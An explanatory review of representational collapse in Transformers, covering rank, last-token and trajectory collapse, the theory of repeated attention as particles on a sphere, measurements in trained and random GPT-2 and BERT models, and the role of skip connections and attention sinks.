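# Representational collapse in Transformers run outside their training conditions: extra depth, long inputs and long generation

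## What collapse means and how it is measured

A Transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, is a neural network that represents each piece of its input as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates those vectors over a series of layers. Representational collapse happens when these vectors become so similar that differences that should affect the model's output are lost. Two inputs, or two words of one input, that call for different treatment end up with almost the same numbers, so every later step gives almost the same result for both. Badly conditioned networks can collapse in this way during training. A network that trained well can also collapse when it is run outside its training conditions, with more layers, longer inputs or longer generation.

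Researchers use "collapse" for several different events, and a measurement that detects one can miss another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the network's parts.

### The parts of a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the Transformer for machine translation. Most language models use a version that reads from left to right and predicts the next piece of text, described in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector of d numbers (512 in the original model), and the model also receives information about the token's position. A token's *activation* at a given layer is its vector after that layer. The activations of all tokens of one input at one layer make up the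 *token cloud*.

Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. To update a token, it scores every token in view by taking the dot product of the updated token's "query" vector and the scored token's "key" vector. The softmax turns these scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the tokens' "value" vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Jurafsky and Martin call attention "really just a weighted sum of context vectors", and because the weights sum to 1, this sum is a weighted average. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

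The rest of a layer works on each token separately. A feed-forward layer passes every activation through a small two-layer network, with the same weights at every position. Skip connections add the outputs of attention and the feed-forward layer to the incoming activation instead of replacing it, so an activation h leaves a layer as h plus an attention term plus a feed-forward term (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). Normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Before any learned rescaling, every normalised activation has length √d, so at that point tokens differ only in direction. A language model stacks 12 to 96 or more of these layers.

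In a left-to-right model, a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting those tokens' attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. A token's activations therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it, so appending text doesn't change any earlier activation.

To generate text, the model multiplies the last token's final activation by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then applies a softmax to turn these scores into probabilities for the next token. A program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

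### Three things that can converge

In *rank collapse*, all the tokens in a single input converge to the same vector or direction, usually as layers accumulate. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) stacks the activations of n tokens as the rows of a matrix X and measures how far X is from a matrix whose rows are all identical. The residual is X − 1xᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones and x is the single vector that best fits all the rows. When the residual is zero, every token has the same activation and X has rank 1, hence the name.

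The name "rank collapse" is slightly inaccurate. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, point out that the matrix can keep full rank however close it is to the collapsed state, as long as it hasn't reached it. Other papers call much the same thing "token uniformity" or "oversmoothing". Masumura and Taki (2025) note in a footnote to *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* that the theory describes all tokens lining up perfectly, whereas in actual Transformers many tokens do so and others do not. Claims of rank collapse in real networks often refer to this partial kind.

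*Last-token collapse* occurs when two different texts lead to nearly the same final vector for the last token. The model predicts the next token from that vector alone, so it must make nearly the same prediction for both texts. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that, under certain assumptions, this happens to a text and a copy of it with the last token repeated, as the text grows longer. For example, a model asked to count the ones in a string of ones must distinguish that string from one with an extra 1. They named the effect "representational collapse", but that is now also the natural name for the whole family of effects, so "last-token collapse" is less ambiguous.

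Rank collapse implies last-token collapse, as Barbero and colleagues showed in the 2025 paper. If a text is extended by repeating its last token, the causal mask lets the second-to-last token of the longer text attend only to the original text, so its final vector equals the last token's final vector in the shorter text. The distance between the two texts' last-token vectors is therefore the distance between the last two vectors of the longer text. If every vector in the longer text lies within Δ/2 of their average, those two lie within Δ of each other. The converse is false, because the last two vectors can coincide while the others stay spread out. Barbero and colleagues link rank collapse to model depth and last-token collapse to context length.

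*Trajectory collapse* happens over time. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, treat generation as a path through a space of states, with one state per token. In what they call "geometric collapse", the path becomes confined to a small, low-dimensional region. They measure this with the correlation dimension, which estimates how many degrees of freedom the path has, and they compute it from vectors of next-token log-probabilities rather than activations. The most obvious symptom is text that repeats one sentence over and over. This can happen without any tokens merging. A model stuck on a 20-token sentence can cycle through 20 states that lie far apart, so a measure of the distance between tokens would look normal.

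Some established terms sound similar to representational collapse but mean something else. In neural collapse, a classifier's last-layer vectors for each class converge to one point late in training, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models are trained on earlier models' output. In attention-entropy collapse, attention weights concentrate on very few tokens, which can make training unstable, as Barbero and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

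### Three ways of leaving the training conditions

A model is *out of distribution* when it runs under conditions that its training did not include. One such condition is applying more layers than in training. Most Transformers do not allow this directly, because each layer has its own weights and a 12-layer model has no thirteenth layer to run. But an experimenter can easily run a model that applies one shared layer repeatedly, such as ALBERT, past its *trained depth*, the number of layer applications in training. Any Transformer can also receive unfamiliar content at ordinary depth and length, such as random tokens or text in a format absent from the training data. Finally, inputs can be longer than any in training, so that each softmax divides its weight among more tokens, though some models have a fixed table of positions that sets a hard limit on input length.

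Experiments do not always separate the effects of long text from those of unusual text. A string of several hundred ones is both long and unusual, so if a model fails on it, the failure alone does not show which property was responsible.

The phrase "long run" is also ambiguous, since it can mean many layers or many generated tokens. Generating more text does not make an ordinary model deeper. A 40-layer model applies 40 layers to every token, however long the text gets. While generating, the model reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from a store called the KV cache. Each layer reads only the keys and values from that same layer, so no path through the cache passes through more than 40 layers. The last layer's output can affect the first layer only through the single vocabulary token that the program picks, which becomes the next input. A long generation therefore adds more predictions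 but no extra updates to any activation, so theorems about what happens as depth goes to infinity do not apply to it without modification.

Long generation does change the input. Each new token joins the context, which may eventually exceed the lengths seen in training, and the model's own output may drift into text unlike anything in the training data. Generation can fail before either happens. In one run that Du and Tanaka-Ishii reproduce, a model starts looping about 50 tokens after a 1,000-token input, a total length that is routine for current models.

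### Measuring a token cloud

Most measurements of rank collapse start from cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, which suits activations that normalisation has scaled to a common length. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the cosines of random pairs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. The activations of a trained model are far from random, so this is only a reference point.

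An input of n tokens has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and the simplest summary is the mean cosine over all of them. *Mass near 1* is the share of pairs whose cosine exceeds 0.9, or an angle below about 26 degrees. Because of this threshold, it jumps from 0 to 1 if the cosine of every pair rises from 0.89 to 0.91.

*Effective rank* describes the cloud as a whole. It is computed from the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the activations. These values give the extent of the cloud, measured from the origin, along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, −Σ p ln p. If k directions have equal shares and the others have none, the effective rank is exactly k; if those k shares are unequal, it is between 1 and k. It cannot exceed the number of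 tokens or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller, so values from a 20-token prompt and a 500-token prompt are not directly comparable.

Three unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, illustrate the measures. Their pairwise cosines are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.17. No pair exceeds 0.9, so mass near 1 is 0. Both singular values are 1.22, so the shares are one half each, the entropy is 0.69 and the effective rank is 2.0. If the vectors are instead at 0, 5 and 10 degrees, the mean cosine rises to 0.99 and mass near 1 rises to 1. The singular values become 1.73 and 0.12, the shares 0.93 and 0.07, and the effective rank falls to about 1.28. Barbero and colleagues measure the distance from identical rows by subtracting the average row from each row, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This distance falls from 1.29 to 0.12.

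All the measures agree in that example, but they disagree when the tokens form clusters. The last three rows of the table describe clouds of 100 tokens in which tokens in the same cluster are identical.

| Token cloud | Mean cosine | Mass near 1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees | 0.17 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Three vectors at 0, 5 and 10 degrees | 0.99 | 1 | 1.28 |
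| Two clusters of 50, at right angles | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| One cluster of 70, and 30 tokens at right angles to it and to each other | 0.49 | 0.49 | 24 |
| Two clusters of 50, in opposite directions | −0.01 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

Two tight clusters at right angles have the same mean cosine and the same mass near 1 as a cloud in which 30 tokens each keep their own direction. Only effective rank distinguishes them, at 2 for the clusters and 24 for the cloud. But effective rank is also 2.0 for the three well-spread vectors in the first row, and there it is mass near 1 that distinguishes them from the two clusters. Two clusters pointing in opposite directions have an effective rank of 1, the same as total collapse, even though the tokens still form two clearly different groups. These cases are a reason to be somewhat suspicious of any single number reported as evidence of collapse or of its absence.

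Even taken together, these measurements do not prove that the model has lost information. Suppose we add a common vector of length 5 to two perpendicular unit vectors, at right angles to both. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.96 and their effective rank falls from 2 to 1.45, but the distance between them does not change, and a later layer could subtract the common vector to recover the original pair. Rounding is harder to undo. Language models often compute in low-precision number formats, and Barbero and colleagues stress that two vectors can become so close that the format cannot store the difference. Once the stored vectors are identical, no later layer acting on them alone can separate them. If they still differ, the way to find out whether the model has lost the difference is to check whether its predictions still depend on it.

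## Why repeated attention pulls tokens together

Attention takes weighted averages, and an average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers that go into it. Take three tokens whose activations are single numbers, 0, 3 and 6. Each token gives a weight of 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each of the others. One layer of attention turns them into 2.25, 3 and 3.75, so the gap between the largest and smallest falls from 6 to 1.5. Each such layer divides the gap by 4, so after 12 of them it is less than a millionth.

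A skip connection adds the attention output to the old values, which gives 2.25, 6 and 9.75. The spread has grown to 7.5, but the mean has doubled from 3 to 6, so the tokens are closer together relative to their size. Normalisation then removes the growth in size. Averaging the old values with the attention output roughly imitates both steps and gives 1.125, 3 and 4.875. Each layer then shrinks the spread to 0.625 of its previous value. This is much slower than with attention alone, but after 12 layers the spread is only about 0.02.

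This example uses the same attention weights at every layer and averages the raw activations. A Transformer recomputes its attention weights from the activations at every layer, and it multiplies each activation by a learned "value matrix" before averaging. Both differences strongly affect whether tokens collapse and how fast.

### Attention with nothing else

For a network made only of attention layers, Dong and colleagues proved an upper limit on the residual, the part of the activation matrix that differs between tokens. If the residual has size r at the start, then after L layers with one head each its size is at most

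c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r^(3^L), where c = 4b/√d_qk.

Here d_qk is the number of entries in a query vector, and b is an upper bound on the product of the sizes of the query-key and value matrices. The size of the residual is a combination of its largest row sum and largest column sum. With H heads per layer, c is H times larger.

In the formula, each layer turns a residual of size r into one of size at most c·r³. If √c·r starts at 0.5, it falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. In ordinary exponential decay, as in the averaging example, the residual is multiplied by the same factor at every layer. This decay is called "doubly exponential" because the exponent 3^L itself grows exponentially with the number of layers L.

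The cube comes from how attention computes its weights. Each activation can be written as a vector shared by all tokens plus the token's own deviation. The softmax cancels any part of an attending token's scores that is the same for every token it scores. Of what remains, the only part that differs between attending tokens is the product of the attending token's deviation and the scored token's deviation. Without this product, all tokens would compute identical weights and collapse in a single layer. Differences in the weights therefore shrink with the square of the deviations. The weights then multiply the deviations once more, so differences in the output shrink with the cube. Tokens that are already similar average each other more evenly and so become even more similar.

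This guarantee applies only if √c·r starts below 1. If it starts at 2, the successive limits are 8 and 512, which don't guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues state the condition 4bH < √d_qk, which requires b to be below 1/6 for a layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. They call the condition pessimistic because networks in their experiments collapsed even when they were far from meeting it.

The theorem leaves out skip connections, feed-forward layers and normalisation. To study skip connections, Dong and colleagues split the network into paths. At each layer, a path goes either through attention or around it. A 12-layer network with one head per layer has 4,096 paths, and only one of them goes through attention at every layer. The average path goes through 6 attention layers. In the averaging example with skip connections, each pass through attention cuts the differences between tokens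 to a quarter, so paths with fewer passes contribute more to the differences that remain. Weighted by that contribution, the average is only 2.4 attention layers.

Dong and colleagues found some sign of this in small models trained to memorise labels, sort letters or find the convex hull of a set of points. They isolated individual paths through these models. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing.

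Their proof that skip connections can prevent collapse shows only that infinitely many settings of the weights keep the residual from shrinking, and their example sets every value matrix to zero, which switches attention off. The proof also concerns the residual's absolute size, but in the additive version of the averaging example, the tokens became relatively closer even as their absolute spread grew. They left finding a tight lower limit as an open problem.

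Feed-forward layers loosen the bound because c gains a factor for how much the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a toy experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a one-layer model to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then repeatedly fed its output back in. Without skip connections or a feed-forward layer, the two paths converged at width 32 but hardly at all at width 128. Adding either component stopped the convergence or slowed it drastically.

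### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, keep the skip connection and normalisation and drop the feed-forward layers. They treat depth as continuous time and each token as a particle. Normalisation gives every activation length 1, so the particles move on the surface of a sphere. The velocity of token xᵢ is the part of

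Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxₖ⟩),

that is perpendicular to xᵢ. Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Dropping the parallel part keeps the token on the sphere. The skip connection survives as the fact that a token moves from where it already is instead of jumping to the average.

The number β, called the "inverse temperature" after a term in statistical physics, controls how selective attention is. At β = 0, every token receives the same weight. When Q and K are identity matrices, which leave vectors unchanged, a token's weight on itself at β = 1 is 1.6 times its weight on a token 60 degrees away. At β = 9, the ratio is 90. In an actual Transformer, the scaling of the scores and the size of the query and key matrices together have the effect of β.

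Most of the theorems set Q, K and V all to the identity, at every depth. Each token then moves towards the others and gives most weight to those it already resembles. Geshkovski and colleagues track this with an interaction energy, which for n tokens is

E = (1 / 2βn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩).

Each pair of tokens adds most to the energy when the two coincide, so the energy is greatest when all the tokens sit at one point. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that the energy never falls as the tokens move. The tokens could still come to rest before the energy reaches its maximum. For example, three equally spaced tokens on a circle pull on each other equally and stay put, but almost any small nudge breaks this balance.

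In three or more dimensions, every arrangement where the tokens stop moving without having merged is unstable, whatever the value of β. Almost every starting arrangement therefore ends with all tokens at one point. Geshkovski and colleagues credit this result to Markdahl, Thunberg and Gonçalves (2017) and to Criscitiello, McRae and colleagues (2024). For tokens on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues prove the same result when β is at most 1 and when it is above a threshold that grows with the square of the number of tokens. They leave the range in between as an open question.

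A simpler argument applies when all the tokens start within one hemisphere. The token nearest the rim can only move inwards because every other token lies further in. The region containing the tokens therefore keeps shrinking until they meet. If there are no more tokens than dimensions, random tokens start in a common hemisphere with probability 1. The argument requires the value matrix to be the identity, but it works for any query and key matrices because attention weights are always positive.

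### Clusters that outlast the network

In simulations, tokens often first gather into several groups that hardly move for a long time before they merge. These groups are called *metastable clusters*. Geshkovski and colleagues saw two of them on a circle at β = 4 and three at β = 9.

Clusters last because the pull between tokens weakens very quickly with distance. On a circle, the pull at an angle θ is proportional to exp(β(cos θ − 1)) sin θ. With β = 9, it peaks at about 19 degrees, and two equally large clusters at right angles each turn by only about 0.007 degrees per unit of time. If one unit counts as one layer, each cluster moves by a third of a degree over 48 layers. More selective attention (a larger β) widens the gap between the time tokens take to form clusters and the time clusters take to merge.

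In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) simulated 200 tokens on a circle with a causal mask and β = 64. By time 150 the tokens had formed seven clusters, which barely moved until at least time 500. Karagodin and colleagues argue that such clusters matter more in practice than the final state, because the time to reach the final state grows at least exponentially in √β. A network that stops while these clusters persist loses the differences between tokens in the same cluster but still separates one cluster from another.

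The clusters form around tokens that start far from all earlier ones. Karagodin and colleagues proved that, on a circle and with identity matrices, such tokens stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with the square of their separation (measured in units of 1/√β). They also proved that if some tokens are held fixed, each of the others ends up close to a fixed one. But they did not bound how long this takes, so a token at the centre of a cluster might drift away before the cluster has formed.

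The proof for attention without a mask also has a gap. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* that nearly clustered tokens move closer together and then stay that way for an exponentially long time. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) proved in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* that evenly spread tokens form loose clusters. Karagodin and colleagues point out that these clusters are too loose for the first theorem to apply.

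### Masks and value matrices

A causal mask does not prevent collapse. The first token attends only to itself, so with an identity value matrix it never moves. The second token attends only to the first and itself, so it drifts towards the first. Later tokens follow in turn. Karagodin and colleagues proved that with this value matrix, for any query and key matrices and almost any starting positions, every token converges to the first token's starting position.

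Other value matrices lead to other endpoints. The ones that matter are the directions that V only stretches or flips, called eigenvectors, and the stretch factor along each, called its eigenvalue. Karagodin and colleagues predict the final arrangement from the largest eigenvalue and the number of independent directions that share it:

| Largest eigenvalue of V | Directions that share it | Final arrangement | Status |
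|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | All | The first token's starting point | Proved for V = identity |
| Positive | Two or more | One point within those directions | Conjecture |
| Positive | One | Two opposite points | Conjecture, proved in part |
| Negative | Two or more | A cloud around those directions | Prediction backed by simulation |
| Negative | One | Two clouds around opposite points | Prediction backed by simulation |

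The table omits the query and key matrices, which affect the route and the speed but, on this account, not the kind of endpoint. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, proved part of the two-point conjecture and extended it to matrices that change with depth. A learned value matrix is unlikely to have two exactly equal largest eigenvalues, so the cases with a single direction look more relevant to real networks than the one-point theorem. Convergence to two opposite points is still severe collapse, because each token retains only which point it went to. Negative eigenvalues make tokens repel each other, and Karagodin and colleagues found some attention heads in ALBERT whose largest eigenvalue is negative.

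Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, studied masks in general, for attention in separate layers without skip connections. Tokens collapse whenever there is some token whose information can reach all the others, directly or through a chain. In a causal model the first token has this property. With a sliding window, where each token attends only to its recent predecessors, the chain is longer: in a text of 1,000 tokens with a window of 100 earlier tokens, the first token's information needs 10 layers to reach the last. Without normalisation, and with learned matrices that stay bounded, the distance from full collapse after t layers is at most

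C(1 − ε^r)^(t/r),

where r is the number of layers the longest chain needs, ε is the smallest weight on any permitted link and C is a constant. Longer chains and more selective attention both slow the guaranteed collapse. Wu and colleagues call this indirect support for local attention. It can only be indirect, because the formula is a ceiling on the distance and the actual collapse may be faster.

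### What normalisation changes

Dong and colleagues argued that normalisation plays no role because it amounts to multiplying by a matrix, which cannot raise the rank. This does not settle whether activations collapse, because they can be nearly identical even at full rank.

Wu and colleagues found that whether tokens collapse under normalised attention depends on the value matrices. If these matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, tokens still collapse exponentially under certain conditions on the mask and the tokens' starting arrangement. With other value matrices, normalised attention can have equilibria of every rank from one to full, even without skip connections.

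An example with two tokens in a plane shows how this is possible. The value matrix triples the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. The first token is at (1, 0) and attends only to itself, so it stays there. The second is at (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away, and gives half its attention weight to each token. The weighted average of the value vectors is (0.75, 1.30), which normalisation shortens to (0.5, 0.87), where the second token started. Averaging turns this token towards the first, but the value matrix's stretching cancels that turn.

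The resting state in this example is unstable, so tokens are unlikely to settle there. If the first token tilts slightly upward, the tilt roughly triples at each layer until both tokens point along the second axis. Wu and colleagues have a stronger result that does not require an exact starting point. They show that with suitable value matrices, a generic class of inputs never collapses completely. Normalisation therefore makes it possible to avoid complete collapse, but whether a model does so depends on its trained weights.

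### Positions and prefixes

The particle models described so far either ignore position or include it in a token's starting vector, where attention can average it away. In *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables*, Imaizumi, Koyama and colleagues (2026) instead give each token a permanent label that affects its interactions at every depth. The label can be a position or can come from prefix tokens inserted before the input at inference. They study a very large number of tokens, identical layers and a simplified form of attention without the softmax denominator.

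Their main example uses rotary position encoding, a common method in which the model rotates vectors by an angle that depends on position before comparing them. Suppose each step in position adds a quarter turn, and four successive tokens sit 90 degrees apart around a circle, arranged so that the rotation exactly cancels the angle between any two of them. Every pair then counts as perfectly aligned, so the energy is at its maximum even though the tokens occupy four different points.

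Imaizumi and colleagues proved that other interactions based on rotation can produce any distribution of tokens around such a circle. With prefix tokens and a suitably designed interaction, the energy-maximising distribution can match any target on the whole sphere.

Positional labels mainly preserve information about position. In a highest-energy arrangement of this kind, each position has one point on the sphere, and the point for one position determines all the others. Two different words at the same position would still end up at the same point. The theorems describe these highest-energy arrangements but do not establish that tokens reach them from a typical start.

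The update rule that follows from this energy also differs from the one in ordinary language models, because it moves each token towards rotated copies of the others. Standard rotary encoding rotates queries and keys but not values, so it changes only the attention weights. The hemisphere argument of Geshkovski and colleagues works for any positive weights, including weights that depend on position. With an identity value matrix, standard rotary encoding would therefore not stop tokens in one hemisphere from collapsing.

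### From infinite depth to a trained network

We can't use these collapse theorems to predict how similar the tokens of an ordinary trained Transformer will be at its last layer. The collapse rates they guarantee are often far too slow to matter. In a causal model with 1,000 tokens, the smallest attention weight is at most 1/1,000, so the ceiling of Wu and colleagues takes about 1,000 layers to fall to 37% of its starting value. For the sliding window above, it takes more than 10^20 layers. But actual collapse can be much faster. If every token attended equally to all tokens, including itself, pure attention would make them identical after one layer.

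The particle model gives sharper numbers in one case. When all tokens start at right angles to each other and there is no mask, every pair has the same cosine similarity γ at any given time, and Geshkovski and colleagues derived its rate of change:

dγ/dt = 2e^(βγ)(1 − γ)((n − 1)γ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βγ)).

For 32 tokens with β = 1, γ reaches 0.9 after about 3 units of time. With β = 9 it takes about 176 units, and γ is still only about 0.015 after 48. The tokens end at a single point in both cases, but at the depth of a real network, the model with β = 1 would have collapsed almost completely and the model with β = 9 hardly at all.

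A trained network also has feed-forward layers, many heads, and different weights in every layer. Geshkovski et al. and Karagodin et al. leave the effect of feed-forward layers as an open problem. A feed-forward layer can enlarge a small difference between two activations but cannot restore one that has vanished. How these effects balance in practice has to be measured, and the result differs between trained and randomly initialised networks.

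Training can set the value matrices, the selectivity of attention and the feed-forward layers so that useful differences between tokens survive to the last layer. Weights that keep tokens apart for 12 layers may not do so for 48, because the training loss is computed only from the last layer's output and does not penalise merging that would happen in later layers. The theory fits best when a model applies the same weights repeatedly, as ALBERT does, because most of the particle theorems assume that every layer shares the same weights.

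## Collapse and its absence on familiar inputs

Trained language models keep the representations of most tokens distinct when they process ordinary text with their usual number of layers. The same architecture with random weights can merge them within a few layers. But working models can also contain groups of tokens with nearly identical representations, and a badly conditioned network can collapse completely on the data it is being trained on.

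### GPT-2 and BERT with trained and random weights

Informal experiments posted online in 2026 measured token clouds in GPT-2, OpenAI's left-to-right language model, and BERT, in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. The experiments covered four sizes of GPT-2, with 12 to 48 layers, and two of BERT, with 12 and 24. The nine prompts included a Wikipedia article, an extract from the *Iliad*, some Python code and a passage of Camus in French, and most had between 300 and 512 tokens. For comparison, the experimenters also ran GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, with random weights of the same norm (overall size) as the trained ones.

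In the random network, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by layer 5. In trained GPT-2 Large, few pairs were that similar, and nearly all of those were members of the same small cluster. The random network did not collapse completely. The experimenters attribute this to each layer having different random weights and so pulling the tokens towards a different point.

The activations of trained models had an effective rank of about 250, although their width ranged from 768 to 1,600 dimensions. The experimenters found it strange that such different models had similar effective ranks. Part of the reason may be that all the models were run on the same prompts, whose length caps the effective rank. In GPT-2, the effective rank fell over the first few layers, rose slowly through most of the network and dropped sharply at the end.

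HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed tokens and leaves isolated ones unassigned, found about 50 clusters in each trained model, containing about half of the tokens. In a 450-token prompt, that is four or five tokens per cluster. If the clusters were equal in size, pairs within a cluster would make up 0.4% of all pairs, so the clusters would barely affect the mean cosine or the share of pairs with a cosine near 1. The random network had fewer and tighter clusters.

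The count of 50 is weak evidence for the particle model's metastable clusters. The experimenters let HDBSCAN treat two neighbouring tokens as a cluster, and with that setting it would find many small groups even among randomly scattered points. They also found that the pattern of similarities between tokens changed little from one layer to the next, but skip connections would produce this even without metastable clusters.

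The interaction energy of the particle model rose steadily in the random network, but not in any trained model on any prompt. This shows that some trained layers push tokens apart on balance. The theorem that the energy never falls assumes identity matrices, so this result does not contradict it.

The experiments used only nine prompts, one of which was a full stop repeated many times. They were not peer reviewed, and a language model wrote some of the explanations of the methods. The gap between trained and random weights is so wide that more prompts would probably not close it, but the figures of 250 and 50 are rough values for these particular texts.

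### Partial collapse in working models

Masumura and Taki found much more merging in a GPT-2 Medium that they trained from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They plotted the cosine similarities between tokens in several layers, and every distribution had a sharp peak at 1. They saw the same peak in a vision Transformer, whose tokens are image patches.

A peak marks the most common similarity value, but only a minority of pairs may have it. If 30% of the tokens were identical and the rest all differed, 9% of the pairs would have a similarity of exactly 1 and the other 91% would spread over a wide range. Masumura and Taki's plots would then have a sharp peak at 1, even though the token representations could still have a high effective rank. Masumura and Taki's network also had different weights from the GPT-2 that OpenAI released, so both sets of measurements could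 be right.

Masumura and Taki then changed the attention layers so that each blends its scores with a running average of the scores from earlier layers. The peak at 1 disappeared, and perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss; lower is better) fell from 20.85 to 19.61. Merged tokens may therefore have made the original model somewhat less accurate. But the change also altered the skip connections and which tokens attend to which, so the improvement could have another cause.

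In *ShiftRAG*, Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) measured how closely tokens align in larger models, and their effective rank, which reflects how many directions they use. They ran Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several documents. Alignment generally rose with depth, and effective rank fell or stayed low in the late layers. Ko and colleagues call this rank collapse and see it as a handicap for document search, where a model has to turn passages into vectors that separate useful evidence from misleading text.

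Collapse is less clearly a handicap for predicting text, which all four models do well. The last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, so two positions that should get the same prediction can share a final activation without making either prediction worse. The sharp drop in effective rank at the end of GPT-2 is consistent with this explanation, so the two sets of measurements disagree less than their descriptions suggest.

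Effective rank also depends on whether the experimenter first scales all activations to the same length. A hundred activation vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other, have an effective rank of 100. If one of them becomes 100 times longer, the effective rank falls to about 20, even though the vectors still point in 100 different directions. Some trained models have a few tokens with "massive activations", which Barbero and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. The GPT-2 and BERT experiments scaled all activations to length 1, which rules out this distortion.

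### What keeps tokens apart

Learned attention weights limit how widely tokens mix. The GPT-2 experiments treated each attention matrix as a network of links between tokens and measured how hard it was to cut that network in two. With random weights, tokens attended broadly to all the tokens available to them, so any cut would break many strong links. With trained weights, the network was much easier to cut because tokens attended mostly within their own groups. Averaging within a group makes its tokens more similar but keeps the groups distinct.

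Experiments suggest that skip connections matter more than theory alone can establish. When Masumura and Taki trained small vision Transformers without them, accuracy on a ten-class image task fell from 64% with 2 layers to 57% with 4, 49% with 8 and 10% with 12, which is the same as guessing. Collapse is a plausible cause, but networks without skip connections are hard to train for other reasons too.

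Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested skip connections more directly. They multiplied the skip connections around the attention and feed-forward layers by a factor α, so that an activation h left attention as αh plus the attention output. They trained small language models at the usual α = 1 and then gradually lowered it. None of the models had collapsed at α = 0.1, but they did when α reached 0.02 to 0.03. A weak skip connection was therefore enough to keep token representations distinct in these networks of 12 and 24 layers, as long as the weights could adapt while it weakened.

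Feed-forward layers do little to separate tokens before training. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, calculated their effect on a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all tokens are identical. With random weights, one feed-forward layer lowers the score by at most 0.011. The calculation does not cover trained feed-forward layers, which may separate tokens more strongly.

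### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention but contributes little content. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text, and this token usually becomes the sink. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of tokens.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token holds useful information for that head. If it goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head's output is close to zero, and the skip connection carries the activation forward nearly unchanged. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the shortest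 value vector of the tokens they plotted.

They also derived an upper limit on how strongly a small change in token i can affect the final activation of token j:

‖∂vⱼ/∂vᵢ‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ (product of the attention weights along the path).

The sum runs over all paths from i to j through the L layers, and C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Under the causal mask, attention to the first token cannot pass on a change to any other token. If a model has one head per layer and every head gives this first token, the sink, a weight of 0.8, then three moves between other tokens contribute a factor of at most 0.2³, or 0.008, to a path. The limit does not account for the fact that changing a token also changes the attention weights.

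Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the network. It spread much more when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, and the attention weights became more even. In a second test, with prompts that asked for sums of more and more numbers, the final activations lay closer to their average without the token than with it, and this difference grew with prompt length. But Gemma normally reads text with this token in front, so removing it also makes the input unfamiliar, which may cause some of the extra mixing.

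Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.3. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts had many more and reached comparable losses. One would expect this if sinks counteract the stronger mixing in long texts.

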